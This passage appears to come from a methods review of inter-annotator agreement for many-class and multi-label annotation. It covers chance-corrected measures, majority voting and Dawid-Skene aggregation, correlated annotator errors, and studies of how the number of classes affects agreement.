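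Moons and Vandervieren pool the annotators' class frequencies as well, so that the measure works for more than two people. Their measure gives 0.50 in the example. They prove that it becomes Fleiss' kappa if every annotator gives exactly one label. Two annotators who differ then disagree on exactly two of the K classes, so the observed and expected shares of disagreements are both 2/K times the shares used in Fleiss' kappa, and the factor cancels in their ratio. Joint omissions raise raw Hamming agreement in a single-choice task too, but they don't affect the corrected figure.

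*Augmenting the kappa statistic to determine interannotator reliability* (Rosenberg and Binkowski, 2004) instead divides each annotator's vote between two labels. Its annotators sorted 380 emails into ten types and could give each email a primary and a secondary label. Augmented kappa gives the primary label a weight p between 0.5 and 1, and the secondary label the remaining 1 − p. To find the observed agreement on an email, it multiplies the two annotators' weights for each class and adds up the products. The table above splits each annotator's vote equally among their labels.

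Augmented kappa is the kappa we would expect if each annotator picked one of their own labels at random. It makes sense if only one label can be right and a second one expresses doubt, but not if both can be right. A and B gave identical answers about dental insurance, yet the message counts as only half an agreement. Even if B had copied all of A's answers, augmented kappa would be 0.62.

For the emails, the average kappa was 0.299 when Rosenberg and Binkowski ignored the secondary labels and 0.281 when they gave both labels equal weight. Equal weighting raised the measured agreement for 47 emails, most often because the annotators had chosen the same two labels in the opposite order, but lowered it for 58 others, because the annotators agreed better on the primary label than on the secondary one.

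### More classes and more labels per item

Allowing several labels can remove disagreements that a single-choice task creates. Marchal, Scholman and colleagues (2022), in *Establishing Annotation Quality in Multi-Label Annotations*, describe an item with two equally good readings. Two annotators who see both readings but can report only one would agree just half the time. But when annotators give more labels per item, they are also more likely to share one by chance.

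Some studies count any shared label as a match, reduce both answers to that label and then calculate Cohen's kappa as usual. This makes the chance level too low, because it comes from data in which each annotator seems to have given only one label per item. An annotator who ticked every class would match any colleague on every item, and those matches would count as real agreement.

Marchal and colleagues instead estimate the chance level by simulation (bootstrapping). For each annotator, they count how often each class occurs and how often the annotator gave one label or two. They then generate artificial answers at those rates, without reference to any item, and measure how often two such answers overlap. The average over many simulated datasets is the P_e used in the usual formula. The same procedure gives a chance level for other measures of overlap.

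They tested the method on artificial datasets of 100 items with five equally common classes. The chance of an overlap rose from 0.20 when no item had two labels to 0.70 when every item did. With ten classes, it rose from 0.11 to 0.38. A direct calculation gives similar figures. If A and B each tick two of K classes at random, B misses both of A's with probability (K − 2)(K − 3)/(K(K − 1)), which is 0.30 for five classes and 0.62 for ten. The table extends the calculation to thirty classes and shows corrected agreement when the annotators share a label on 75% of the items.

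| Classes (K) | Chance, one label each | Chance, two labels each | Corrected, one label each | Corrected, two labels each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 30 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

At the same raw agreement, chance-corrected agreement rises with the number of classes on the list and falls with the number of labels per item. "Number of labels" can mean either, and some later papers conflate the two. For example, *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) cites Marchal and colleagues as showing that expected overlap drops with "the number of labels" and the share of double-coded items, even after correction for chance. In Marchal and colleagues' simulations, expected overlap fell with more classes but rose with more double labels, and corrected agreement did the reverse.

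*Evaluating the Capabilities of Large Language Models for Multi-label Emotion Understanding* (2024) found the highest agreement among real annotators in the language where they mostly chose a single emotion per item. Marchal and colleagues set the raw agreement in their simulations themselves, so those simulations don't show how real annotators respond to a longer list of labels.

Chance agreement can also matter when the list of classes is long. *Classifying Chinese Questions Related to Health Care Posted by Consumers* counted a match if either the main or the minor topic of one annotator matched either topic of the other, and reported raw agreement as kappa on the grounds that chance agreement would be close to zero with so many categories. But if two annotators each pick two labels at random from thirty equally common classes, the probability that they share at least one is 0.13, and it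 is higher if some classes are more common than others.

In Marchal and colleagues' own data, which had 19 classes, it was 0.34. Two experts had given each of 884 one-sentence continuations one or two labels for how it related to the text before it, for instance as a reason or a contrast. The first expert gave two labels for 11% of the items and the second for 66%, although both had the same instructions.

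| Measure | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any shared label, uncorrected for double labels | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| Any shared label, bootstrapped | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| First expert's labels that the second also gave | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| F1, bootstrapped | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Second expert's labels that the first also gave | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
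| Augmented kappa | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.38 |

F1 combines the two one-way shares into a single score that is high only if both shares are high. For the same labels, the corrected scores range from 0.38 ("fair" on the Landis and Koch scale) to 0.73 ("substantial").

If the team wants one dependable label per item, 0.68 is the relevant figure, because the experts usually had a label in common. If it wants the full set of relations, the F1 of 0.50 is more relevant, because it reflects how often the experts disagreed about a second label. Augmented kappa is a poor fit, since these experts gave two labels only when they thought both were true.

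Keeping only the shared label, however, gives more influence to the expert who assigns fewer labels, and common classes are more likely to be kept than rare ones. Marchal and colleagues therefore warn against using the shared labels to estimate how often each class occurs.

### One raw score and three chance models

With Hamming agreement, the chance model matters even more than it does for a single choice. Menzner and Leidner show this in *Multi-Label Agreement*, which breaks the corrected score for a whole dataset into scores for the individual classes. The overall score is a weighted average of the class scores, and the weight of each class is 1 minus its chance agreement:

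overall score = Σ (1 − P_e,j) × score_j / Σ (1 − P_e,j)

Here j runs over the classes. If p is the share of annotators' decisions that tick a class, the weights are as follows.

| Chance model | Weight of a class | p = 0.50 | p = 0.05 | Never ticked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled frequencies, as in Fleiss' kappa | 2p(1 − p) | 0.50 | 0.095 | 0 |
| AC1 | p² + (1 − p)² | 0.50 | 0.905 | 1 |
| S (chance fixed at 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

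With pooled frequencies, common classes dominate the overall score and unused ones have no effect on it. AC1 gives the most weight to classes that no one ticks, on which the annotators agree perfectly. S weights all classes equally. The pooled version equals Krippendorff's alpha with Hamming distance, except for alpha's small-sample correction.

Menzner and Leidner work through an example in which three annotators looked for 31 types of bias in four sentences from news articles. The annotators ticked 28 of a possible 372 boxes and never used 20 of the types. Hamming agreement was 0.914. Correcting for chance reduces this to 0.23 with pooled frequencies (chance agreement 0.888), 0.90 with AC1 (0.112) and 0.83 with S (0.5).

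Dropping the twenty unused types lowers Hamming agreement to 0.76, AC1 to 0.65 and S to 0.52, but leaves the pooled score at 0.23. Unused classes therefore inflate AC1 as well as S. Menzner and Leidner still advise against removing them afterwards to get a preferred result. If all three annotators really considered all 31 types, agreement should be calculated over all of them.

They also calculate the lowest possible value of each score, given how often the annotators ticked each type. With three annotators and two possible answers, at least one pair always agrees, and for rare classes most pairs must agree. The minimum is −0.34 with pooled frequencies, 0.83 under AC1 and 0.70 under S. An AC1 of 0.90 is much less impressive when the minimum is 0.83. All three scores lie 43% of the way from their minimum to 1, because each is a rescaling of the same raw agreement.

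The example illustrates the method but is not evidence of whether the bias labels are reliable. All three annotators gave the first sentence the same single label. Without that sentence, the pooled score would fall from 0.23 to 0.03.

Menzner and Leidner also simulated annotators who ignored the items and ticked each class at a fixed rate. When that rate was 20%, the average score was about zero with pooled frequencies, 0.53 under AC1 and 0.36 under S. AC1 and S would be higher still for the rarer classes in a long list, just as AC1 was about 0.90 for the dialogue that was 95% statements.

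The kappa paradox still affects the pooled score within each class. When simulated annotators got each decision wrong 10% of the time, the pooled score was 0.63 if half the boxes should have been ticked and 0.52 if a fifth should have been. Augmented kappa performed worst, giving annotators who never made a mistake 0.38 when a fifth of the boxes should have been ticked and 0.04 when four-fifths should have been.

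### When joint omissions should count

An annotator may leave a box unticked because they rejected the class or because they never considered it. Menzner and Leidner give the example of aircraft engineers with a checklist of possible defects. Most boxes should stay empty, and two engineers who both leave a box such as "cracked rotor" unticked have agreed about something that matters. They contrast this with the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. People disagree about which it shows, but all agree that it shows no other animal. Adding fifty more animals to the list would raise Hamming agreement without making the duck-or-rabbit labels any more reliable.

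Joint omissions, where two annotators both leave a class off an item, should count as agreement if the annotators decided on every class and a correct "no" is worth about as much as a correct "yes". Annotators are more likely to decide on every class when a form asks thirty separate questions about each message than when they pick whatever comes to mind from a menu. Marchal and colleagues doubt that annotators consider every class when a scheme is large. Some schemes for relations between sentences have more than forty classes, and annotators probably weigh only the few that seem plausible. For such tasks, Jaccard or MASI with a correction for chance is a better main measure than Hamming agreement, which counts joint omissions.

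Jaccard similarity ignores labels that neither annotator ticked, so it is undefined (0/0) when neither ticks anything, even if "none of these" is a valid answer. Moons and Vandervieren had this problem with three teachers who marked exam answers by ticking feedback comments. Two of the teachers agreed that no comment applied to one student, but the corrected Jaccard measure had to exclude that student. A team can avoid the problem by making "none of these" a separate class or by counting two empty answers as a match.

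Lists with subtopics need another rule. If annotators see "editing" only after ticking "writing", those who didn't tick "writing" never decided against "editing". Moons and Vandervieren compare annotators on a subclass only if they had the chance to choose it, and give less weight to subclasses that few annotators saw.

An item left without any labels may not have been judged. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026), three annotators could give each text any of eight emotions or none, and one of them left most texts blank. That annotator's F1 with the other two, averaged over the emotions, was about 0.08 on the full dataset. On the 184 texts that annotator had labelled with an emotion, it was 0.38 to 0.40, not far below the 0.49 between the other two. Neither figure is a fair measure of the annotator's reliability, because the lower one counts every blank as a decision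 that no emotion was present, and the higher one leaves out all the blanks, including any meant as an answer. An explicit "no emotion" box would have shown which blanks were answers.

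## Theory: when a few annotators' majority is wrong

Teams usually combine several annotators' answers into one reference label by voting. Whether the vote is more reliable than a single annotator depends more on how the mistakes are distributed than on the number of classes. A few votes are enough to improve on a single annotator if the mistakes are spread over many wrong classes. Extra votes may add little, or even make the label worse, when mistakes concentrate on one wrong class or annotators err on the same items.

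### From two votes to five

With two annotators, there is a majority only when they agree. The annotators in the earlier model are right 70% of the time, work independently and spread their errors evenly over the wrong classes. With ten classes, two such annotators disagree on half the messages. If the team settles each disagreement by tossing a coin, the final label can be right in two ways. Both annotators are right with probability a², or exactly one is right, with probability 2a(1 − a), and the coin picks the correct label half the time. The accuracy of the final label is therefore a² + a(1 − a) = a, the same as one annotator's.

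The second annotator still helps find doubtful messages. A label that both annotators chose is right 98% of the time with ten classes but only 84% of the time with two, because with two classes, annotators who are both wrong always choose the same label.

Three annotators produce a correct majority with probability a³ + 3a²(1 − a), or 0.784. With two classes, this is the accuracy of the final label. With ten, the annotators may also give three different answers. If the team then picks one at random, accuracy rises by a(1 − a)²(K − 2)/(K − 1) = 0.056, to 0.84. The table extends the calculation to other numbers of votes, again with random tie-breaking. Its last column gives the share of messages on which no class has more than half the votes.

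| Annotators per message (n) | Accuracy, K = 2 | Accuracy, K = 10 | Accuracy, K = 30 | No majority, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.16 |

For annotators of a given accuracy, the majority label is wrong less often when there are more classes. Three annotators choose a wrong majority label for 22% of messages with two classes, but for only 3% with ten. However, with ten classes, 19% of messages have no majority. A team that discards them loses about a fifth of its data, and these are probably the harder messages. One of the three answers is correct in nine out of ten of these cases, so a fourth person choosing among them could label most of these messages correctly.

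### When the errors go to one rival

The figures above depend on errors being spread evenly across the wrong classes. Suppose annotators label a business letter correctly 45% of the time and call it "editing" the other 55%. The most common label is then right 42.5% of the time with three votes, 40.7% with five and about 16% with 101. If the errors were spread evenly over nine wrong classes, it would be right 55% of the time with three votes and 71% with five.

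Individual accuracy is 45% in both cases, but the margin differs. The margin is the probability of a vote for the correct class minus the probability of a vote for the most likely wrong class. It is −0.10 in the first case and about 0.39 in the second.

The oldest result about whether a majority is right is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It covers majority votes between two options, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains. If voters decide independently and each is right with the same probability, above one half, then the probability that the majority is right increases with the size of the group and approaches 1.

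*Epistemic democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) extended the theorem to plurality votes among many options. Voters no longer need to be right more than half the time, as long as they are more likely to choose the correct option than any other single option. With ten classes, annotators who are each right only 20% of the time would eventually produce the correct label by plurality as more of them voted, if their errors were evenly spread, because each wrong class would attract only about 9% of the votes.

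Conversely, if any wrong class is likelier than the correct one, the probability of a wrong plurality label approaches 1 as votes are added, as Aeeneh, Zlatanov and Yu (2023) prove in *New Bounds on the Accuracy of Majority Voting for Multi-Class Classification*. When all classes are equally common, the overall error rate approaches the share of classes for which this is true. For example, if annotators usually mistake three of thirty topics for something else, the final labels will be wrong for 10% of the messages, however many people vote. When annotators differ in skill, the condition applies to the average of their probabilities, so a large group can reach the correct label despite a few poor annotators, but a group of three often can't.

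### How many votes are enough

When the margin is positive, a short derivation gives a number of votes that is always sufficient. To compare the correct class with one rival, we score each vote +1 for the correct class, −1 for the rival and 0 for any other class. The expected score per vote is at least the margin. The rival ties or wins only if the scores of n votes add up to zero or less. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent quantities strays from its expected value, the probability of this is at most exp(−n × margin²/2).

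There are K − 1 rivals, so the probability that at least one of them ties or wins is at most (K − 1) × exp(−n × margin²/2). Setting this to δ, the error the team is willing to permit, and solving for n gives

n ≥ (2/margin²) × ln((K − 1)/δ)

Li and Yu (2014), in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, prove this bound for annotators whose errors are evenly spread and whose accuracy may differ. The table shows how many votes the bound requires for an error of at most 5%.

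| Margin | K = 2 | K = 10 | K = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 17 | 29 | 36 |
| 0.4 | 38 | 65 | 80 |
| 0.2 | 150 | 260 | 319 |
| 0.1 | 600 | 1,039 | 1,273 |

The margin matters far more than the number of classes. At a fixed margin, going from two classes to thirty roughly doubles the bound, because K appears only inside a logarithm, while halving the margin quadruples it. Adding classes can even lower the bound. If accuracy stays at 70% and errors are evenly spread, the margin grows from 0.40 with two classes to 0.69 with thirty, and the bound falls from 38 votes to 27.

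These numbers of votes are guaranteed to be enough, but a team may need far fewer. When annotators are right 70% of the time on ten classes, the bound is 24 votes, but five are enough to reach 95% accuracy. With two classes, the bound is 38 votes and 15 are enough. Aeeneh and colleagues give a bound that is often tighter. If each vote goes to the correct class with probability p and to a given rival with probability q, then after n votes the rival ties or wins with probability at most 2 × exp(−n(√p − √q)²). Summing this over the nine rivals in the ten-class example gives 14 votes instead of 24, which is still nearly three times the five needed.

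A team doesn't know the margin in advance, but in the simplest model it can infer the margin from an agreement coefficient. If classes are equally common and errors are evenly spread, the margin is a − (1 − a)/(K − 1) = (Ka − 1)/(K − 1), and corrected agreement is the square of the margin. A corrected agreement of 0.44 then implies a margin of 0.67.

But the five topics that were each split into two indistinguishable halves also had a corrected agreement of 0.44. There the margin is zero, because annotators choose between the correct half and the other one by chance. The majority will be right for half the messages however many people vote. A coefficient of 0.44 can therefore occur where five votes would make the labels nearly perfect or where no number of votes would improve them. A table of which classes annotators confuse is a better guide to whether more votes will help, though it doesn't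 show which of two confused classes is correct.

### Voting on sets of labels

In a multi-label task, teams usually vote on each class separately and keep the labels that more than half the annotators ticked. Suppose a message has three true labels among thirty classes. Each annotator ticks any given true label with probability 0.6 and any given false one with probability 0.02, and all these decisions are independent.

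A majority of three annotators selects a given true label with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648, and a given false one with probability 0.0012. The vote gives exactly the right set if it keeps all three true labels and none of the 27 false ones, which has probability 0.648³ × 0.9988²⁷, or about 26%.

| Rule for keeping a label | Each true label kept | At least one false label | Exact set |
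|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator's ticks | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| At least 1 of 3 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| At least 2 of 3 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| At least 3 of 5 | 0.68 | 0.002 | 0.32 |
| At least 2 of 5 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.69 |

Two-of-three voting removes almost every false label, so nearly all the remaining mistakes are missing labels. Adding two annotators helps little if the team still requires a majority. Accepting a label when only two of the five annotators tick it raises the share of exactly correct label sets from 32% to 69%.

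The majority can be wrong because a tick is stronger evidence than a blank. Annotators are 30 times as likely to tick a true label as a false one (0.6/0.02), but only 2.45 times as likely to leave a false label blank as a true one (0.98/0.4). Two ticks and three blanks therefore favour the label by 30²/2.45³, or about 61 to 1. Only three of the thirty classes apply, so the odds are 1 to 9 before anyone votes and nearly 7 to 1 in the label's favour afterwards.

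If annotators found each true label only 40% of the time, a majority vote would be worse than a single annotator. It would keep 35% of the true labels with three annotators and 32% with five, and with many annotators it would drop almost all of them. This is a realistic risk when the list of classes is long, because annotators may never consider some of the classes that apply. The share of votes needed to keep a label should then lie between the rates at which annotators tick false labels and true ones, and it need not be one half. A team needs a sample with trusted labels to estimate these two rates.

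Sometimes an item has several acceptable labels and the team needs only one. If each item has one correct label, the plurality label can be wrong only if at least half the votes are wrong. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) shows that this threshold falls to 1/(ℓ + 1) of the votes when each item has up to ℓ correct labels.

To see why, suppose a wrong label wins and a share w of all votes is wrong. The winner's share is at most w, and none of the ℓ correct labels has more votes than the winner. The correct votes therefore make up at most ℓw of the total, so 1 − w ≤ ℓw and w is at least 1/(ℓ + 1).

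For the father's meal plan, the labels "food", "health" and "money" are all correct. If three annotators each choose a different one of these and two others choose "travel", the wrong label wins with 40% of the votes. In larger groups, a wrong label could win with little more than a quarter of the votes. Hanneke and colleagues also show that a plurality vote is wrong at most ℓ + 1 times as often as its average voter. This guarantee doesn't require independent voters, but it is weak. With three correct labels and annotators who are wrong 10% of the time, the plurality label could still be wrong for 40% of the items. The guarantee also applies only to choosing one acceptable label, not to recovering the whole set.

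### Learning how each annotator errs

Counting votes treats every annotator and every mistake alike. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates how each annotator errs, without an answer key, and weights the answers accordingly. The method gives each annotator a table with a row for each true class and a column for each possible answer. The entry in the row "business letters" and the column "editing" is the probability that this annotator labels a business letter as editing. The method assumes that annotators err independently once the true class is fixed. It proceeds as follows.

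1. For each message, take the shares of the votes as a first guess at the probability of each class.
2. Use these probabilities to estimate how common each class is and to fill in each annotator's table.
3. For each message, multiply the frequency of every class by the probabilities, under that class, of the answers the annotators gave. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probabilities stop changing, then give each message its most probable class.

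The number of classes affects how much one good annotator should count. Suppose A is right 90% of the time, B and C are each right 60% of the time, errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong classes, and all classes are equally common. B and C agree on a label, and A chooses a different one. With two classes, A is right with probability 0.80, so A's label should overrule the majority. With ten classes, the label from B and C is right with probability 0.67 and A's with probability 0.30, because B and C would rarely choose the same wrong class by chance.

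The method can also correct a majority that is wrong for a predictable reason. The annotators in the earlier example call 55% of business letters "editing". If they label only 5% of editing requests as business letters, and the two classes are equally common, then an item that one annotator labels "business letters" and two label "editing" is about three times as likely to be a business letter. Choosing the more probable class gives 85% accuracy on the two classes, compared with 71% for the majority vote.

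Errors that fall unevenly across the wrong classes give information about the correct label to someone who knows the pattern. Vempaty, Varshney and Varshney (2013), in *Reliable Crowdsourcing for Multi-Class Labeling using Coding Theory*, therefore call evenly spread errors the "worst case" in information, although they are the best case for simple vote counting.

The tables are hard to learn. The entries in a row add up to 1, so each row has K − 1 unknowns and each annotator's table has K(K − 1). That is 2 unknowns for two classes, 90 for ten and 870 for thirty. If five people each label 1,000 messages with thirty topics, the method has to estimate 4,350 error probabilities from 5,000 answers. For a topic that covers 1% of the messages, it has to estimate a row's 29 unknowns from about ten answers per annotator.

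Li and Yu note that the full model often overfits small datasets, fitting chance patterns as if they were annotators' real habits. They describe two simpler versions. One gives each annotator a separate accuracy for each class (K unknowns), and the other gives each annotator a single accuracy for all classes. Both assume that errors are spread evenly across the wrong classes, so they can identify a careless annotator but not a pair of easily confused classes.

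#### Simulated and real gains

Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, measured the gain over majority voting in simulations with 1,500 yes-or-no items and twelve simulated annotators. Five annotators were right 85–97% of the time, five 58–72% and two 35–50%. A few annotators, chosen at random, voted on each item. Beskorovainyi repeated the simulations without the two worst annotators, and again with annotators who missed a true "yes" more often than a true "no".

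| Simulated annotators | Method | 3 votes | 5 votes | 7 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix | Majority | 0.812 | 0.873 | 0.910 |
| Original mix | Dawid–Skene | 0.882 | 0.944 | 0.970 |
| Without the two worst | Majority | 0.854 | 0.911 | 0.942 |
| Without the two worst | Dawid–Skene | 0.887 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| More misses of "yes" | Majority | 0.794 | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| More misses of "yes" | Dawid–Skene | 0.881 | 0.950 | 0.975 |

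In the original mix, five votes with Dawid and Skene's method gave better labels than seven with majority voting. The advantage was smallest when the annotators were most alike and largest when their errors were lopsided. A simpler scheme raised an annotator's weight a little after each agreement with the group and lowered it after each disagreement. It was no better than majority voting with three votes, and nearly every annotator's weight drifted to the maximum.

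These conditions favour the method. The artificial annotators erred independently and at fixed rates, as the method assumes, and for each annotator it had to estimate only two unknowns from hundreds of votes. A team with thirty topics can't use these results to predict how well the method would work for them.

Dawid and Skene's method has done much worse than plain voting on some real datasets. Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2026), in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, compared several methods on existing datasets with known answers. One had 700 items, ten classes and 44 annotators, who labelled about 67 items each. Plain voting got 71% of the labels right, and Dawid and Skene's method got 10%, which is no better than guessing. Each annotator gave fewer answers than the 90 unknowns in a ten-class table, so some overfitting is likely. But the method also scored 50% on a balanced two-class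 dataset where voting scored 89%, which the number of unknowns can't explain. Scores this close to guessing look more like a failed fit than the method's normal performance.

Li and Yu's weighted vote, which estimates one accuracy per annotator, reached 80% on the ten-class data. On another dataset, with five classes and 20 votes per item, it and plain voting both reached 86%. When there are many classes, a single weight per annotator seems a safer first step than a full table of errors.

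These methods also depend on the majority usually being right, because they evaluate annotators against labels derived from the annotators' own votes. Aeeneh and colleagues describe the result as a feedback loop. If most annotators share a misconception, the method may give more weight to them and less to the few who know better, and so amplify the majority's error.

#### When plain voting is already the best method

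Purificato and colleagues also show that no method can improve on counting votes if all annotators are equally accurate, errors are evenly spread and classes are equally common. The plurality label is then always the most probable one, apart from ties, so even a method given every annotator's error rates and the frequency of every class could not do better.

Plain voting remains the best method when class frequencies are unequal, as long as the most common class is at most (K − 1)a/(1 − a) times as common as the rarest. This is because each vote by which one class leads another multiplies the odds in its favour by that factor. For annotators who are right 70% of the time, the limit is 2.3 with two classes, 21 with ten and 68 with thirty, so plain voting remains best under more uneven frequencies when there are more classes.

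Very uneven lists can still exceed this ratio. In the earlier example, where 80% of the messages are about programming and nine other topics share the rest equally, programming is 36 times as common as health. If two annotators say "health" and one says "programming", the message is more likely to be about programming, by 36 to 21. A team that wants to find the rare topics may still prefer the majority label, because choosing the most probable class tends to give rare topics the labels of common ones.

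### When annotators make the same mistakes

All the voting calculations so far assume that annotators err independently. In practice, they read the same ambiguous wording and the same guidelines, and they often share a background. The correlation ρ measures how much their errors coincide. It is 0 if one annotator's error on an item makes another's no more likely, and 1 if they always err together. If two annotators are each wrong on 30% of items, both are wrong on 9% of items when their errors are independent, and on 15% when ρ = 0.3.

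Score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let v be the variance of one score. The average of n independent scores has variance v/n. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ). Setting this equal to v/m and solving for m gives the number of independent votes with the same variance:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation (ρ) | 3 votes | 5 votes | 20 votes | Upper limit |
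|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 20 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |

If the correlation ρ between annotators' errors is 0.3, five annotators are worth little more than two independent ones, and an unlimited number would be worth 1/ρ, or about 3.3. Replacing some annotators with people who make different mistakes would help more than adding similar annotators. The same applies to language models used as annotators, which often share errors even when different companies built them.

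The formula is only a guide to the vote's accuracy, because it describes the spread of the average score. Suppose that in a two-class task annotators are right 80% of the time on four-fifths of the messages, but only 30% of the time on the remaining fifth, whose wording is misleading. Their overall accuracy is 70%, and the correlation between their errors is about 0.19. By the formula, an unlimited number of votes would be equivalent to about five independent ones, which would give 84% accuracy. But the vote's accuracy never gets above about 81%, and it settles at 80% with very many votes, because a larger group is more likely to be wrong on the misleading messages. Accuracy is 76% with three votes and 79% with five, so the first few annotators provide most of the possible gain.

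Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) similarly correct Condorcet's theorem. They call its assumption that voters are independent "notoriously violated" and prove a version without it, in which large groups are better than small ones but can still be wrong. Vempaty and colleagues found that labels became less accurate when annotators' reliability was correlated, and again when annotators relied on common sources of information.

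Correlated errors are hard to detect from the votes alone, since a shared mistake looks like agreement. Having similar annotators label the same items again shows how stable the majority label is, but a stable label may still be wrong. To estimate ρ, a team needs some items whose correct labels it knows from another source, such as a specialist or the person who wrote the message.

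## Experiments and meta-analysis on the number of classes

According to the formulas, a longer list of classes lowers chance-corrected agreement mainly when annotators can't tell the new classes apart. This is hard to test on real annotators because studies with longer lists usually differ in other ways. *MultiProSE* (2025), for example, reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.765 for three sentiment classes and 0.709 for five emotion classes in the same Arabic texts, and mentions the number of classes as a reason agreement is difficult. But sentiment and emotion are different questions, so the two extra classes may not have caused the gap.

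A better test would give comparable annotators the same items with different lists of classes. Such experiments are rare, and most of the evidence comes from designs that don't meet all of these conditions.

### A meta-analysis of 96 studies

In *What Determines Inter-Coder Agreement in Manual Annotations?*, Bayerl and Paul (2011) combined 346 raw agreement percentages from 96 studies. The annotators in these studies identified the sense in which a word was used, transcribed speech sounds, or marked features such as stress and intonation (prosodic transcription). Agreement averaged 81% and ranged from 13% to 100%.

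To explain this spread, Bayerl and Paul tested one feature of the studies at a time. For the number of classes, they report a standardised coefficient (β) of −0.28, meaning that agreement was 0.28 standard deviations lower when the number of classes was one standard deviation higher. The coefficient was also negative within each field, at −0.29 for word senses (after they removed an outlying study), −0.21 for prosodic transcription and −0.22 for speech sounds.

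The paper's text and table disagree about the main result. The text gives −0.28 for the number of classes and −0.09 for the number of annotators, while the table reverses them. Two rows of the table are probably swapped. The table's −0.09 is based on 334 percentages, which is the sum of the 114, 138 and 82 that the text gives for its analyses of the number of annotators in the three fields. The results for classes within each field are also much closer to −0.28.

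Even a correlation of −0.28 is weak, because it means the number of classes accounts for only about 8% of the variation in agreement. At −0.09, it would account for less than 1%. Agreement was also higher with training, averaging 86% for intensively trained annotators and 70% for untrained ones. Because Bayerl and Paul tested each feature separately, some of the apparent effect of having many classes may come from other features of those studies. The studies of French, for instance, tended to have finer classes, more annotators and less training.

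Published percentages also depend on when a team stops trying to improve them. Agreement averaged 86% in projects that produced data for automatic annotation, but 74% in studies of reliability itself. Bayerl and Paul think teams work harder on agreement where their field expects a high figure. If a team with thirty classes keeps revising its guidelines until it reaches 80%, its published figure will understate the difficulty of using a long list.

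Bayerl and Paul analysed raw agreement rather than kappa, because only 95 of the 446 agreement figures they found in the three fields were kappas, and the standard error of a kappa depends on class frequencies that papers rarely publish. Raw agreement usually falls as classes are added, even if annotators stay equally accurate. Bayerl and Paul also suggest a cognitive cause, since annotators with a longer list have more options to remember and finer distinctions to make. They are confident that this explains part of the effect, but their data can't separate it from the statistical cause. They expect a meta-analysis of kappa to find a smaller effect or none if only the number of classes matters, and a larger one if annotators have trouble with similar classes.

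### Many word senses or similar word senses

Research on word senses comes closer to separating the two causes, because dictionaries differ in how finely they divide a word's meanings. Bayerl and Paul cite a 2009 review by Roberto Navigli that put the upper limit of agreement at 90% for coarse senses and 67–80% for fine ones. Those figures come from different studies, but Brown, Rood and Palmer (2010), in *Number or Nuance*, compared fine and coarse senses on the same sentences.

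The experiment used 40 verbs, with about 70 sentences for each. The fine senses came from WordNet, a large lexical database. The coarse ones came from OntoNotes, an annotated collection of texts whose makers had grouped related WordNet senses. WordNet lists eight senses of the verb "control", including having power over something, lessening its intensity and making a machine work. OntoNotes has two, one for exercising power or holding something within limits and one for checking something against a standard. Separate pairs of annotators worked with each list.

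| Comparison | List | Average number of senses | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sentences | Coarse | 6.2 | 91% |
| All sentences | Fine | 14.6 | 56% |
| Sentences with the most common coarse sense | Fine, full list | 14.6 | 59% |
| Sentences with the most common coarse sense | Fine, shortened list | 5.6 | 53% |

The first comparison shows a large advantage for coarse senses, but the coarse list was also less than half as long. For the second, Brown and colleagues chose 35 sentences per verb that all used its most common coarse sense. One pair of annotators saw every WordNet sense of the verb, and another saw only those within this coarse sense. Agreement was 53% with the shorter list and 59% with the full list, a difference that was not statistically significant.

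Agreement was 53% with the shortened fine list and 91% with the coarse list, although the two lists were about equally long. Brown and colleagues estimated that coarse senses raised agreement by 19.3 percentage points after adjusting for the number of senses, which is about half of this 38-point gap. The adjustment can hardly explain the discrepancy, because the lists are so similar in length. More likely, the regression coded fine senses as −1 and coarse senses as +1, which would make its coefficient half the difference between them.

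The gap probably exaggerates how much coarser classes improve agreement. The OntoNotes team tested its senses for each verb on 50 sentences and regrouped the senses if agreement was below 90%. Annotators therefore agreed on 91% partly because the team had already looked for distinctions that people agree on. A team that writes down six broad topics without testing them probably won't get the same result.

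The second comparison is also limited, because the senses that Brown and colleagues removed were mostly ones that annotators with the full list could easily rule out. Their result shows that removing clearly wrong options doesn't make the remaining choice easier, but a long list of plausible options could still reduce agreement. For the chatbot messages, this suggests that dropping "travel" from the list would do little to improve agreement on whether a message is about editing or business letters.

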